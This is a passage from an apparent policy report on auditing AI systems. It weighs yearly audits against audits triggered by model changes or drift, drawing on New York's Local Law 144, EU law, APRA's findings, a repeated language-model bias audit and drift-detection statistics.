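Most of what went wrong with Local Law 144 had little to do with its yearly interval, although critics of periodic audits sometimes cite it as proof that yearly audits don't work. If the law had required an audit after every retraining, employers would still have decided for themselves whether it applied to them. They would have had the same reasons to withhold bad results, and more results to withhold. Auditors would have calculated the same narrow set of ratios from the same incomplete data, and employers could still have ignored them. A trigger would also have let employers decide in their own favour whether a retraining was big enough to count.

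Enforcement already depended on an incident trigger, because the department acted when somebody complained. But the hotline was sending most calls elsewhere when the Comptroller's staff tested it, so the absence of complaints looked like compliance. For two years the department had no scheduled check that would have exposed the fault. The staff's test calls, which revealed it, were much like the deliberate tests of monitoring that Srivastava recommends. A routine yearly check of audit dates would have helped too, so on this point the New York record supports keeping some periodic checks.

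Two of the failures concern timing. Under the one-year rule, an audit remains valid even if the tool changes during the year, and because the choice of data is open, a new audit can cover an old period. Requiring a new audit whenever the tool changes would fix the first problem, provided someone outside the firm could tell that it had changed. Fixing the second requires a rule about which data to use, whatever triggers the audit. The reports don't identify versions of the tool, so it is unknown how often either failure led to an undetected problem. Evidence from outside New York is needed to tell whether models change enough within a year to make this serious.

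An audit in Barcelona provides a little evidence on both scope and time. Galdón-Clavell audited a job-matching service run by the city's economic development agency, using about 497,000 records that paired candidates with vacancies between September 2017 and September 2022. Staff search a commercial platform and then choose a shortlist by hand. The records contained nobody aged 55 or over, although that group makes up 15.6% of the city's labour force. A New York bias audit would have missed this because it doesn't cover age. Even if it did, neither the audit nor a dashboard tracking shortlisting rates could calculate a selection rate for people who never entered the process. Galdón-Clavell found the gap by comparing the candidates with official labour statistics, a check an auditor can make without a signal to prompt it.

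The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates in Barcelona narrowed from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022. Galdón-Clavell takes this as support for continuous monitoring. A single audit in 2017 would have given a poor picture of 2022, but the gap narrowed by an average of about one point a year, which a competent yearly audit could have tracked. Evidence for more frequent checks has to come from systems that change faster.

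### Yearly audits with more behind them

The European Union's Digital Services Act avoids several of New York's problems. Article 37 requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The European Commission designates these services, so a firm can't decide for itself that the law doesn't apply. The auditor must have access to the relevant data and premises, and gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. Unless the opinion is positive, the firm has a month to adopt a report on how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations, or to justify not doing so. The first audit reports came out in late 2024.

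The platform still selects its auditor and can remove confidential material from the public version, though the Act limits how long an auditor can keep the same client and what other services it can sell to that client. Article 34 also requires platforms to assess the risks of their services every year and again before they introduce a feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. However, the platform does the extra assessment itself, and the outside auditor reviews it at the next yearly audit.

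Yearly audits have not yet begun for the companies that build the most capable AI models. Illinois passed SB 315 in July 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers. The law takes effect at the start of 2027 and the audits begin in 2028, so there are no results to assess yet.

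The White House may get outside auditors into these companies sooner through voluntary commitments. Under an accord signed in September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported in December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies are choosing auditors before they have the standards, and auditors need criteria to reach a finding.

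### A regulator's case against the snapshot

The most direct official criticism of periodic assurance comes from finance. In late 2025, the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA) examined how selected large banks, insurers and superannuation trustees, which run pension funds, were using AI. APRA (2026) published its observations in a letter to the whole industry on 30 April. All the firms were adopting AI, and many were trying it for tasks such as processing loan applications, sorting insurance claims and detecting fraud.

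APRA found that firms were relying on point-in-time and sample-based checks, which it called "ill suited to probabilistic models that learn, adapt and degrade over time". Few had continuous validation or monitoring that would catch drift, bias or a failed control promptly. Many internal audit and risk teams lacked the skills and tools to assess AI, and their work often lagged behind firms' adoption of it.

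The supervisor's judgement carries some weight, since APRA can examine firms from the inside and doesn't sell monitoring software. But the letter doesn't name the firms or give their number, and it doesn't describe a case where a scheduled check missed a problem that continuous monitoring would have caught. It also doesn't measure the harm from the weakness it reports. The shortage of skills would weaken triggered audits too, because alarms are of little use if staff can't investigate them.

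APRA does not ask firms to give up scheduled assurance. It expects them to assess risks thoroughly before deploying a system and throughout its life, and to monitor it continuously in proportion to how critical its use is. It also expects boards to have clearly defined triggers for acting when a system doesn't work as expected. APRA isn't proposing additional requirements at this stage, but it has warned that it will take stronger supervisory action against firms that fail to manage these risks, and pursue enforcement where appropriate.

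APRA also wrote in the letter that many of the firms' AI systems come from suppliers, and that it saw little evidence of contract terms covering audit rights, model updates or notice of incidents. Without such terms, a bank that wants to audit after every change might not learn that its model had changed.

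## Changes to a system as a reason to audit it again

The case for triggered audits starts from the premise that AI systems change materially between scheduled audits. A direct way to test this is to run the same audit on a system twice, a year apart, as Mika Facchini of the Technical University of Munich did with language models in *Auditing a Moving Target*.

### The same audit a year later

Facchini asked each model to act as a venture capitalist, read a short pitch from a start-up seeking money for a language-learning tool, and say whether it would invest and how many euros. Only the founder varied between pitches. Facchini used 36 names to signal gender and one of six origins, and paired each name with three elite universities (Harvard, Oxford and Tsinghua) and three less prestigious ones in the same countries (Utah, Sussex and the Harbin Institute of Technology). A model judged each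 of the resulting 216 founders 25 times, so one run took 5,400 calls.

The first round, on 14 September 2025, covered one model each from OpenAI, Google, Mistral and DeepSeek. Facchini ran the audit again exactly a year later, adding the four firms' newer models and one from Anthropic. A third round, in October 2026, used six different pitches. The whole study took 248,400 calls over 13 months.

The main measure was the education premium, the extra money a model gave to founders from the elite universities. The study needed a large effect common to all the models, so that a change would stand out from random variation. Facchini doesn't claim the premium is unfair, since education isn't a protected characteristic and investors may have economic reasons to value it.

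By September 2026, Facchini could repeat the audit unchanged on only one of the four original models. Google had shut its model down, Mistral had retired its own, and Together AI had withdrawn DeepSeek's model from the hosting service Facchini had used. The remaining model was a dated version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Providers offer dated versions so that customers can keep using the same model.

GPT-4.1 gave different answers a year apart under the same name. In 2025 it gave elite founders €16,950 more than the others on average, and a year later €12,966 more. This premium fell from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations. Some other effects changed more. Founders with French names had received 0.30 standard deviations more than founders with white American names, and this gap disappeared. The penalty for a British university compared with an American one shrank by 79%. The prompts were identical to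 the byte, so a change of wording can't explain the differences.

The evidence that GPT-4.1 changed is good but not conclusive. Taken together, the nine effects that Facchini measured differed between the two years by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.005). But no single effect passed the strictest test, which allows for the small number of founder names and for testing nine effects at once. In the October round, the education premium moved only from 0.37 to 0.38 over five weeks, so its one-year fall looks larger than ordinary variation. The advantage for female founders moved about as much in those five weeks as it had in a year, so its change may be noise.

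Nobody knows why the answers changed. OpenAI may have altered how it ran the same model or put a different model behind the name, and the answers alone don't show which. In the first round, Facchini's software didn't log which model had answered, and OpenAI's usage history no longer goes back that far, so the only evidence that GPT-4.1 produced the 2025 answers is the code that requested it. Facchini also settled on the hypotheses about change after collecting the first two rounds of data, and repeated each run only once, which is not enough to measure normal variation between runs.

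A fund that relied on one of the withdrawn models would have had to switch, so Facchini also compared each original model with its successor. The pattern of effects differed in all four pairs. DeepSeek's older model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than others, and gave the elite founders it funded about €30,000 more. In the newer model, the gap in funding rates grew to 33 points but the gap in amounts shrank to about €9,000, so an auditor who rechecked only the amounts would have reported an improvement.

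Three of these four comparisons also span a year, so they can't separate the effect of the new model from the effect of time. A fund would get both effects at once, so the distinction hardly matters to it. Facchini tested the two OpenAI models on the same day. Their overall patterns differed, but the difference in the education premium was not statistically significant after correction for multiple testing.

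### What the old audit was still good for

The education premium kept the same direction, with elite founders receiving more in all sixteen runs of the language-learning pitch, across five firms and 13 months. In the October round, which also covered businesses such as delivery software and second-hand children's clothes, Facchini found the premium in 33 of 36 combinations of model and pitch. The three exceptions all came from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

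The 2025 audit's figures were therefore out of date, but the audit was still useful as a warning. If a fund had refused to use any model with a premium of at least 0.20 standard deviations, which by convention is a small difference, all four models would have failed in September 2025 and all six a year later. But a fund that had used the 2025 figure to correct GPT-4.1's offers would have been wrong by about €4,000 per founder. How long a finding stays valid depends partly on how close the result was to the threshold. A hiring tool with an impact ratio of 0.50 could change a good deal and still fail a test with a threshold of 0.80, whereas one that passed at 0.81 might fail after a slight change.

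Facchini suggests auditing whole classes of models, because a bias found across a provider's successive models will probably be in the next one too. This seems sensible for biases that models share. But Facchini chose the education premium because it was likely to be widespread, so its persistence is weak evidence about other effects. The advantage for female founders also appeared in all sixteen runs, while GPT-4.1's preference for French names was gone within a year. An auditor would have to test several models to learn which biases they share.

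The size of the premium also depended on the business. For five of the six models, it was 1.6 to 2.7 times as large for one pitch as for another, a wider range than GPT-4.1 showed over the year. Facchini ran the pitches in a fixed order, so some of the difference could be due to change during the run. Even so, a fund that tested a model on one pitch and then used it for every kind of start-up probably had an inaccurate figure from the first day, and auditing more often wouldn't have fixed that.

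Evidence from other settings is mixed. Facchini cites researchers who queried GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in March and June 2023 and found large differences between the two months in how the models handled mathematics, sensitive questions and code. Another team tested GPT-3.5 on 18 biases in managers' decisions and found that its answers were largely consistent between an earlier and a later version.

Organisations that run their own models can also choose not to change them. In *AI Impermanence*, Brecker, Lins and colleagues (2025) report on 25 interviews with AI engineers, assessors and researchers, who said that organisations typically avoided retraining their systems, partly because they feared undesirable changes. The interviews date from 2022, and firms may have become more willing to retrain since. But if a model is frozen, there are no model changes to trigger an audit, and the remaining risk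 is drift in the inputs. The first premise is therefore well supported for language models rented from a provider, but it doesn't hold for every AI system.

### How much warning providers give

In October 2026, Facchini read the public documentation and contracts of the five model providers and Together AI to find out who controls the timing of these changes. The minimum notice these companies state before withdrawing a generally available model ranges from none to six months.

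| Firm | Stated minimum notice | Notice given for a model in the study |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | 3 months |
| Mistral | 6 months | 3 months |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Model still in service |
| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks | Only the removal date is on record |
| Google | None | About 3.5 months |

OpenAI and Mistral both gave half their stated notice. OpenAI's policy allows a shorter period for safety or compliance reasons, but the company gave no reason for shortening the notice for GPT-4.1, which it will shut down in January 2027. The firms state their notice periods in documentation that they can edit at any time. None of the public contracts requires the firm to keep a particular model unchanged or to announce changes to it, although large customers may have negotiated better terms.

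Three months' notice may be enough time to audit a replacement, but a yearly schedule wouldn't require an audit in that time. If the retailer's auditor comes every January and the provider withdraws the model behind the hiring tool in June, the replacement could run for seven months before its first audit. A withdrawal notice is a clear trigger for an audit because it is public, dated and issued before the change.

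Changes to a model that stays in service are harder to detect. OpenAI says that it changes its infrastructure configuration a few times a year and that this can change a model's output. On 8 October 2026, Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google announced the switch in its changelog, but the model's responses did not indicate it.

### When the law treats a changed system as new

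Article 43 of the European Union's AI Act requires a high-risk system that has passed a conformity assessment to go through a new one after a "substantial modification", even if only its current deployer will use it. The first assessment takes place before the provider puts the system on the market. It checks the system against the Act's requirements on matters such as accuracy, data and human oversight. Depending on the type of system, the provider or an outside body does the assessment.

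Under the Act, a change is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the original assessment and it either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose for which the system was assessed. Using the retailer's hiring tool to choose which employees to promote would change its purpose. An unplanned retraining that made the tool much less accurate for older applicants would leave its purpose the same but put its compliance in doubt.

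A new assessment can build on the previous one. Schnurr (2026) notes in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* that the concept comes from EU product-safety law. Under the Commission's guide to that law, firms needn't repeat tests on aspects of a product that a modification doesn't affect. This is close to Srivastava's approach of rechecking only the evidence that depends on the changed part.

The trigger has no track record, because the high-risk duties don't apply yet. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, which include hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Lawmakers postponed them partly because the technical standards were late. The first standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, came out only in October 2026.

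### Changes planned in advance

The exemption for planned changes exists so that a firm can improve its system without a full assessment every time. Under Article 43(4), when a system continues to learn after release, changes to it and its performance don't count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them at the original assessment and recorded them in the technical documentation.

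The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses a similar approach for medical software, called a predetermined change control plan. According to *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026), the plan specifies the changes the manufacturer expects to make to the model, and the methods and controls for making them while keeping the device safe and effective. The manufacturer also monitors the device's performance in real use. Once the FDA has authorised a plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without applying again.

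A plan for the hiring tool might allow monthly retraining on the previous twelve months of applications, using the same types of data. It could require the provider to test each new model on a fixed set of past applications, and to release it only if accuracy has fallen by no more than two percentage points and every group's impact ratio is at least 0.80. Only models that met these conditions would be covered by the plan and go into service without a new assessment. The assessor would examine the rules once instead of examining twelve models a year.

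The plan's effectiveness depends on its limits, which the provider drafts. Schnurr notes that providers can choose strategically how broadly to define the original assessment, because this determines how much reassessment happens later. A provider that wanted to avoid the trigger could describe its future changes in very general terms. An outside assessor can refuse such a plan, but this check is missing when the provider assesses its own system.

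Permitted changes can also affect the people who use a system. Ferrario and Hatherley point out that users learn from experience when to trust a system's output. If an update makes the same input produce a different output, a doctor's sense of when to trust the tool may be out of date, even though the update complied with the plan. The law would not require a new assessment, but the doctor would still need to know about the change.

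### Hard cases

Suppose the hiring tool now sends each application to a rented language model, along with written instructions. The tool's provider adds a sentence telling the model to prefer applicants without employment gaps. Nobody has retrained the model, but people who took time off to raise children will rank lower. Correcting a spelling mistake in the same instructions would probably change nothing important. The legal test depends on an edit's effect, not its size, so the provider has to measure the effect before it knows whether it needs a new assessment. In practice, every edit would need at least a quick, cheap check.

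The Commission uses a simpler rule to decide when someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) explains that the threshold is reached when the modification uses a third of the computing that went into training the original. The rule is easy to apply, but it would be a poor audit trigger because it would miss changes that require no training, such as the sentence about employment gaps.

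A new retrieval database, a store of documents that software searches for passages to give the model with each request, raises different problems. In one of Schnurr's examples, a retailer feeds performance reviews and attendance records into a tool built to rank outside applicants, uses it to evaluate staff for promotion, and adds analysis of video recordings. This is likely to be a substantial modification because the purpose, data and functions have all changed. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, a deployer that makes a substantial modification takes on the provider's duties, so the retailer would be responsible for the new assessment.

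The case is less clear if the retailer adds its own interview notes but still ranks only outside applicants. The purpose is the same, so the answer depends on whether the notes affect compliance. Recruiters may also add notes every day after the retailer connects the database, and a trigger that goes off when someone connects a new source won't go off again as the contents change.

Safety filters can change while the model stays the same. According to Facchini, Anthropic redeployed its Fable 5 model on 1 July 2026 with a new safety filter and unchanged weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. This may have made no difference to most customers, but a filter that blocks text about weapons could, for example, stop a hiring tool from processing some former soldiers' CVs. An auditor who compared only the weights would find no change. Schnurr lists changes to filters among those that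 can affect a system's compliance, along with changes to human oversight, which may involve no software.

Monthly retraining is the simplest case if a plan covers it. Without a plan, someone must decide whether each new model is substantially different, and the specialists interviewed by Brecker and colleagues said that even experts find this difficult. An assessor often can't predict how a new batch of data will change a model's decisions. Changes that look important may have little effect, and changes that look minor may have a large one. The interviewees also said that tools for reassessing a system after each update were too expensive for some uses and typically checked only parts of the system. Only four of the 26 interviewees were assessors, and the tools may have improved in the four years since, but the effects of new data are still hard to predict. A trigger based on how much the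 data has changed therefore won't reliably identify the retrainings that substantially change the model.

Small updates can also add up, a problem that Srivastava's framework leaves largely open. Suppose the hiring tool has an impact ratio of 0.90 for women at the January audit, and each retraining lowers it by 0.01. After eleven retrainings it is 0.79, below the 0.80 threshold. A rule that compares each model with the previous one and ignores changes smaller than 0.02 would never trigger an audit. A rule that compares each model with the one audited in January, and allows a fall of up to 0.05, would trigger one after the sixth retraining, when the ratio is 0.84.

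Comparing a system with its audited version solves the problem only for qualities that somebody measures. For the rest, Schnurr suggests that the EU's AI Office consider periodically reassessing whether a series of minor updates has added up to a substantial modification, which would be a backstop audit. Schnurr otherwise wants routine updates to stay outside the rule, and wrote the paper for CERRE, a research centre on regulation whose members Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported the series, so a bias towards more audits seems unlikely. Schnurr also warns that the reassessment would add to firms' costs.

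A change to one system can affect another. Schnurr describes a hospital where one system estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and another uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. The first provider retrains its model within the limits of its plan, and the estimates for elderly patients improve. But the ward system was tested with the old estimates, so its alarms may get worse. Neither provider has a duty to reassess anything, because the update was exempt and nobody modified the ward system. The hospital is probably best placed to notice the problem, if it tests the two systems together.

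AI agents, which plan and carry out series of actions with outside tools, can store memories and adjust to feedback while in use. Their behaviour may therefore change without an update or other event that would trigger an audit. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that high-risk agents can't currently meet the EU AI Act's requirements if nobody can trace how their behaviour has drifted. If regulators accept this reading, tracing those changes will be a condition of selling such agents in the EU.

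### Changes that nobody announces

Like the firms that APRA examined, the retailer may not learn that a supplier has changed the model. It sees only a score for each applicant, and the provider of the hiring tool may not notice the change either. ETSI requires a re-check at every deployment, but that doesn't help if the language-model company changes the model and the tool's provider deploys nothing new.

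Schnurr finds that the AI Act largely doesn't address how firms should notify each other of modifications. The Act does require the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of a model inside it to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. The two firms could include advance notice of changes, but the article doesn't mention it, and the retailer isn't a party to the agreement.

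Facchini proposes that every response from a model should carry a version record giving the model the customer requested, the model that answered, and a technical fingerprint of the configuration. With such records, a customer could have detected Google's switch from the first redirected response. An auditor could also determine later which model had made a disputed decision, which Facchini couldn't do for September 2025.

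Recording the model's name isn't enough, though. Between September and October 2026, the education premium of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 rose from 0.71 to 0.88 standard deviations, while the model name in its responses stayed the same. Facchini can't tell whether this was a real change or unusually large random variation. If it was real, a record containing only the name would have falsely reassured customers. The fingerprint would have to cover filters and default settings as well as the model. Requesting a dated version has the same weakness, as the GPT-4.1 case showed.

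Facchini also proposes obliging providers to announce changes. The notice periods would be set in law or contracts instead of on editable web pages, and a withdrawal notice would create a duty to audit the replacement.

Ferrario and Hatherley object to telling users about every update, because the important ones would get lost among the rest. They want providers to set thresholds in advance and report only the changes that matter to a particular group of users. This could work between the hiring-tool provider and the retailer. It would work less well for a language-model company, which can't know that a minor adjustment to a filter will affect former soldiers applying for jobs in shops. It would make more sense for the company to announce every change to the firms that build on its model, and for those firms to test the changes and pass on the ones that matter.

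A firm can avoid most of the problem by running a model on its own computers, which is possible when the developer has published the weights. The model then changes only when the firm changes it. Running a model this way requires skills and equipment that many retailers don't have, and it rules out models that are available only as a service.

The retailer can submit the same set of invented applications every week and compare the scores, even if its suppliers don't cooperate. Facchini's study was a large version of this test. Such a test can reveal a change regardless of its cause or whether anyone announced it, but only if the change affects the kinds of applicants in the test set.

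## Performance signals and what they miss

A fixed set of test applications can reveal a change in the model, but not in the applicants or the jobs. The retailer needs signals from real use to notice those changes. The second premise of the case for triggers is that important changes show up in measurable signals.

The error rate on labelled cases is the most direct signal of accuracy. Measuring calibration, the match between predicted risks and actual frequencies, also requires labels. A firm that can't wait for labels can estimate performance without them, look at the model's confidence, or check whether the model's inputs or outputs have drifted. These signals are available almost at once, but they indicate accuracy only if certain assumptions hold.

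Researchers call drift in the inputs covariate shift, and drift in the relation between inputs and correct answers concept drift. In label shift, the correct answers change in frequency, as when a larger share of applicants would do well in the job. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) adds corrupted data, such as a broken form that leaves a field blank, and points out that corruption and concept drift can look alike in an error rate. They need different remedies, because retraining on corrupted data would build the fault into the model.

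### Labels that come late or never

Suppose a faulty update leads a bank's AI system to approve a loan to someone who stops paying two years later. Until then, the loan looks like a correct decision and doesn't raise the error rate. The bank may make thousands of similar loans in the meantime.

Banks shorten the wait by defining default over a fixed period. Default usually means three missed payments in 12 months (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023, *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*). A bank that takes on 100 customers with an average predicted risk of 5% still has to wait a year to see whether about five of them default.

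When a bank refuses an applicant, it never learns whether that person would have repaid, so the case has no label. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, and it can make a worse model look better. Suppose the bank's model approves 600 of 1,000 applicants and 30 of them default, a rate of 5%. A stricter model would have approved only 500 of those 600, of whom 20 default, a rate of 4%. The default rate is lower, but 90 of the 100 additional people the stricter model turns away would have repaid.

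Statistical corrections can recover some of the missing information. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, 2026) combines a correction for selective labels with one for covariate shift. On intensive-care records, the combined method's estimates followed a model's true error more closely than estimates from methods that corrected for only one of the two. The method assumes that decisions about who got a label depended only on recorded information. This assumption fails if, for example, a loan officer refuses applicants because of unrecorded conversations.

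### Choosing which errors to count

Even with complete labels, a firm can monitor the wrong metric. The US Veterans Health Administration scores more than five million patients a year on their risk of hospitalization or death within 90 days, and several of its offices treat the top tenth as high-risk. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) recalculated the scores for each year from 2016 to 2020 and compared them with the patients' outcomes, using 27.8 million observations of 7.2 million veterans.

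The 2016 and 2018 scores showed no significant drift. By 2020, however, the share of high-risk patients who were hospitalized or died had fallen from 18.3% to 14.3%. Overall accuracy, calculated from the published counts, was about 89.9% in both years. Accuracy was not a useful measure here, because a rule that flagged nobody would have been right for more than 96% of patients.

Most of the fall occurred because the share of all patients who went into hospital or died dropped from 3.8% to 3.0%, mainly during the pandemic, while the score kept flagging a tenth of patients. The score still caught about 48% of the patients it was meant to find, so it ranked patients about as well as before, but those it flagged were less likely to go into hospital or die. This affected a measure of care that the agency builds on the score, the proportion of high-risk patients who get a palliative care visit.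 That proportion hardly changed between 2018 and 2020, but the share of those visited who were false positives rose from 61% to 69%.

A hospital admission model also held up on one measure while getting worse on another. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* took a model trained on emergency patients from 2016 and 2017 and ran it on six later years of data. The AUROC is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen patient who was admitted above one who wasn't, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It averaged 0.875 in this simulation, slightly better than the 0.860 in training. But the average daily error in the number of beds rose from 0.04 to 7.4, which an audit triggered by a fall in the AUROC would have missed. Some of that rise is the usual gap between the data a model was fitted to and new data, although performance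 worsened mainly between 2020 and 2022.

### Calibration can slip first

When a model is calibrated, about 20% of the patients it gives a 20% risk turn out to have the outcome. A model can lose calibration and still rank patients well, but using a fixed risk threshold to decide whom to act on will then select too many patients or too few.

In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four AI systems in a large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months after deployment. Nobody changed the models or their decision thresholds during that time. The calibration slope in the table is ideally 1. A slope below 1 means the model's high risk predictions are too high and its low ones too low.

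| What the system predicts | Wait for the label | AUROC before deployment, in the first six months, and later | Calibration slope at the same stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on the ward | 1 to 3 days | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 3 to 14 days | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 |
| Diagnosis in outpatient clinics | 2 to 8 weeks | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 |
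| Adverse outcome after a scan | 7 to 30 days | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 |

In the ward and sepsis systems, calibration worsened within months while the AUROC barely changed. In the scan system, however, the AUROC fell noticeably early on, so calibration isn't always the better early warning.

Kopanitsa also examined two signals that need no labels, namely how many of the expected inputs were missing and how late the data arrived. Both tracked the loss of calibration much more closely than changes in patient demographics did, and they changed either before it or at the same time. In the ward and sepsis systems, the gaps were mostly in recent vital signs, pending laboratory results and unfinished staff notes. This is encouraging for triggers, because software can count blank fields as soon as they occur. But the study covered four anonymous systems in one organisation, and an association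 doesn't show how often an alarm on missing data would be false.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

Suppose half of the retailer's applicants have less than two years' experience, 30% have two to five years, and 20% have more. At the last audit, the hiring tool was right for 90%, 80% and 70% of the applicants in these groups, respectively, or 83% overall. This month, the groups make up 30%, 30% and 40% of applicants. If the tool's accuracy within each group hasn't changed, its overall accuracy is now 79%.

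This is a simple form of importance weighting, which gives more weight to old labelled cases that resemble the new ones. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes the assumption that this and many other label-free methods make, that the inputs have changed but their relation to the correct answers hasn't. If the retailer has moved its staff from tills to warehouses, the tool might be right for only 60% of applicants, but the estimate would still be 79%.

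Another approach estimates accuracy from the model's confidence. Many models attach a probability to each answer, and if these average 0.85, a simple estimate is that 85% of the answers are right. This is usually too high, because neural networks tend to be overconfident. In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) correct the probabilities separately for each class, using labelled data from before deployment. A model trained on many harmless moles and few cancers, for example, may be overconfident about the moles and underconfident about the cancers.

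Li and colleagues tested their tool on photographs and on images of skin lesions, under 197 kinds of shift. Its estimates of accuracy were off by 3.1 percentage points on average, compared with 4.9 for the best existing method. Its estimates of precision, the share of positive predictions that are right, were off by 24 points on average. Estimates this rough would have had little chance of detecting the four-point fall in precision at the Veterans Health Administration. Li and colleagues also chose different combinations of methods for different tasks and measures, so a firm with a new task may get worse estimates.

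They acknowledge that estimating accuracy from unlabelled data requires assumptions. Their tool suits a hospital that buys a new scanner better than one that starts treating a different population. For severe shifts, they recommend labelling a small sample. They also recommend that a person review the system if estimated performance falls below the acceptable level or if measures of confidence disagree.

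### The population stability index

The cheapest check ignores accuracy and asks only whether the data look different. The population stability index, which ETSI used in its forecasting example, sorts cases into bins and compares each bin's share of the total then and now:

index = sum over all bins of (new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Every bin contributes zero or more, because the difference and the logarithm always have the same sign. The table shows the index calculation for the retailer's applicants in two different months.

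| Experience | Old share | April share | Contribution | May share | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 2 years | 50% | 35% | 0.0535 | 30% | 0.1022 |
| 2 to 5 years | 30% | 30% | 0 | 30% | 0 |
| Over 5 years | 20% | 35% | 0.0839 | 40% | 0.1386 |
| Index | | | 0.14 | | 0.24 |

With a limit of 0.20, only May would set off an alarm.

The customary limits for the population stability index (PSI) come from credit scoring. Potgieter, van Zyl and colleagues (2023), in *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, trace the index and its limits of 0.10 and 0.25 to an example in a 1994 book by Lewis, and call the limits arbitrary. Yurdakul (2018), in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, objects that people use them without reference to how often they produce false alarms or miss real shifts. Software makers don't all use the same limits. Minitab's *Details about the Population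 Stability Index (PSI)* treats 0.2 as a severe difference, and advises users to consider adjusting the limits according to how well they correspond to the model's performance.

The limits also don't depend on the number of cases. If 20 people apply in a week, moving four of them from the least experienced group to the most experienced is enough to produce the May figure. With so few applicants, chance alone would push the index above 0.20 in roughly one week in six. If a million people apply, 150,000 of them can move between the same groups and the index will be only 0.14. Potgieter and colleagues propose a statistic whose limits depend on the sample size.

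### Alarms without harm, and harm without alarms

Even a perfectly measured index can mislead, because accuracy could stay the same, fall or rise with the May shift's index of 0.24. If the hiring tool is right for 80% of applicants in every experience group, its accuracy stays at 80%. If it is right for 90%, 80% and 70% of applicants in the three groups respectively, accuracy falls by four points, and if those figures are reversed, it rises by four points.

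When the retailer moves its staff to warehouses, the same people apply and the index stays near zero, but the tool picks the wrong ones. In a lending example from Du Pisanie and colleagues, a debt-collection scorecard can look stable while inflation or higher interest rates reduce borrowers' ability to pay. More sophisticated statistics don't remove the problem. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) notes that standard two-sample tests can't directly test whether the relation between inputs and answers has changed. The tests it suggests for concept drift need labels or substitutes for them.

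The index also does not identify the cause of a shift. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a scorecard that treats people with more than two recent credit enquiries as high-risk. In their example, a new lender enters the market and checks everyone's record for marketing purposes, so everyone gains an enquiry. The data change just as they would if riskier people had started applying.

Monitoring a model's outputs instead of its inputs can miss shifts that cancel out. If one change in the loan applicants raises the predicted risk of default and another lowers it, the average prediction may stay the same, and an analyst who tracked only that average would conclude that nothing had changed.

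### What detectors did on real data

*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) used the arrival of COVID-19 as a natural test of drift detection. The experiment covered 239,235 chest X-rays from a Canadian hospital group and a model that looks for 14 conditions. The best-performing detector, which compared both the images and the model's outputs over time, picked up the first wave after a delay, while the model's AUROC stayed roughly level.

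COVID-19 wasn't one of the 14 conditions, so a failure to recognise it couldn't count as an error. A hospital might well have wanted an audit even though the alarm came with no apparent harm. Kore and colleagues also warn that drift can make labels unreliable when software extracts them from radiologists' reports, as it did here.

Researchers tested a drift detector on X-rays by adding extra patients of one type. It detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but detected an increase in patients over 65 only when it reached 30%. Sample size also mattered. With 500 images, the detector never detected an increase in male patients, and with 4,000 it did so only at a 40% increase. A small hospital could take months to collect 4,000 X-rays, so a drift signal isn't necessarily faster than waiting for labels.

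Kore and colleagues see drift detection as a way to decide when to pay for new labels. It can also show that an existing labelled sample is out of date. If the retailer's auditor kept testing the tool on a sample with the old mix of applicant experience, the auditor would measure 83% accuracy, although the tool's accuracy on May's applicants was 79%.

Later detectors are designed to ignore harmless shifts. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) presents one that did this in tests on images and health records, with statistical guarantees that hold under certain assumptions. The share of harmful shifts it caught varied noticeably from run to run, so users have to tune it carefully. *Label-Free Concept Drift Assessment for Reliable AI in Emerging Wireless Applications* (Tziouvaras, Fortuna and colleagues, 2025) reports strong results for two detectors in wireless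 networks. They scored between 0.88 and 0.94 on one task and between 0.80 and 1.00 on another, where 1 means no missed drift and no false alarms. These are narrow technical settings, and expecting the same results in hiring or lending would be risky.

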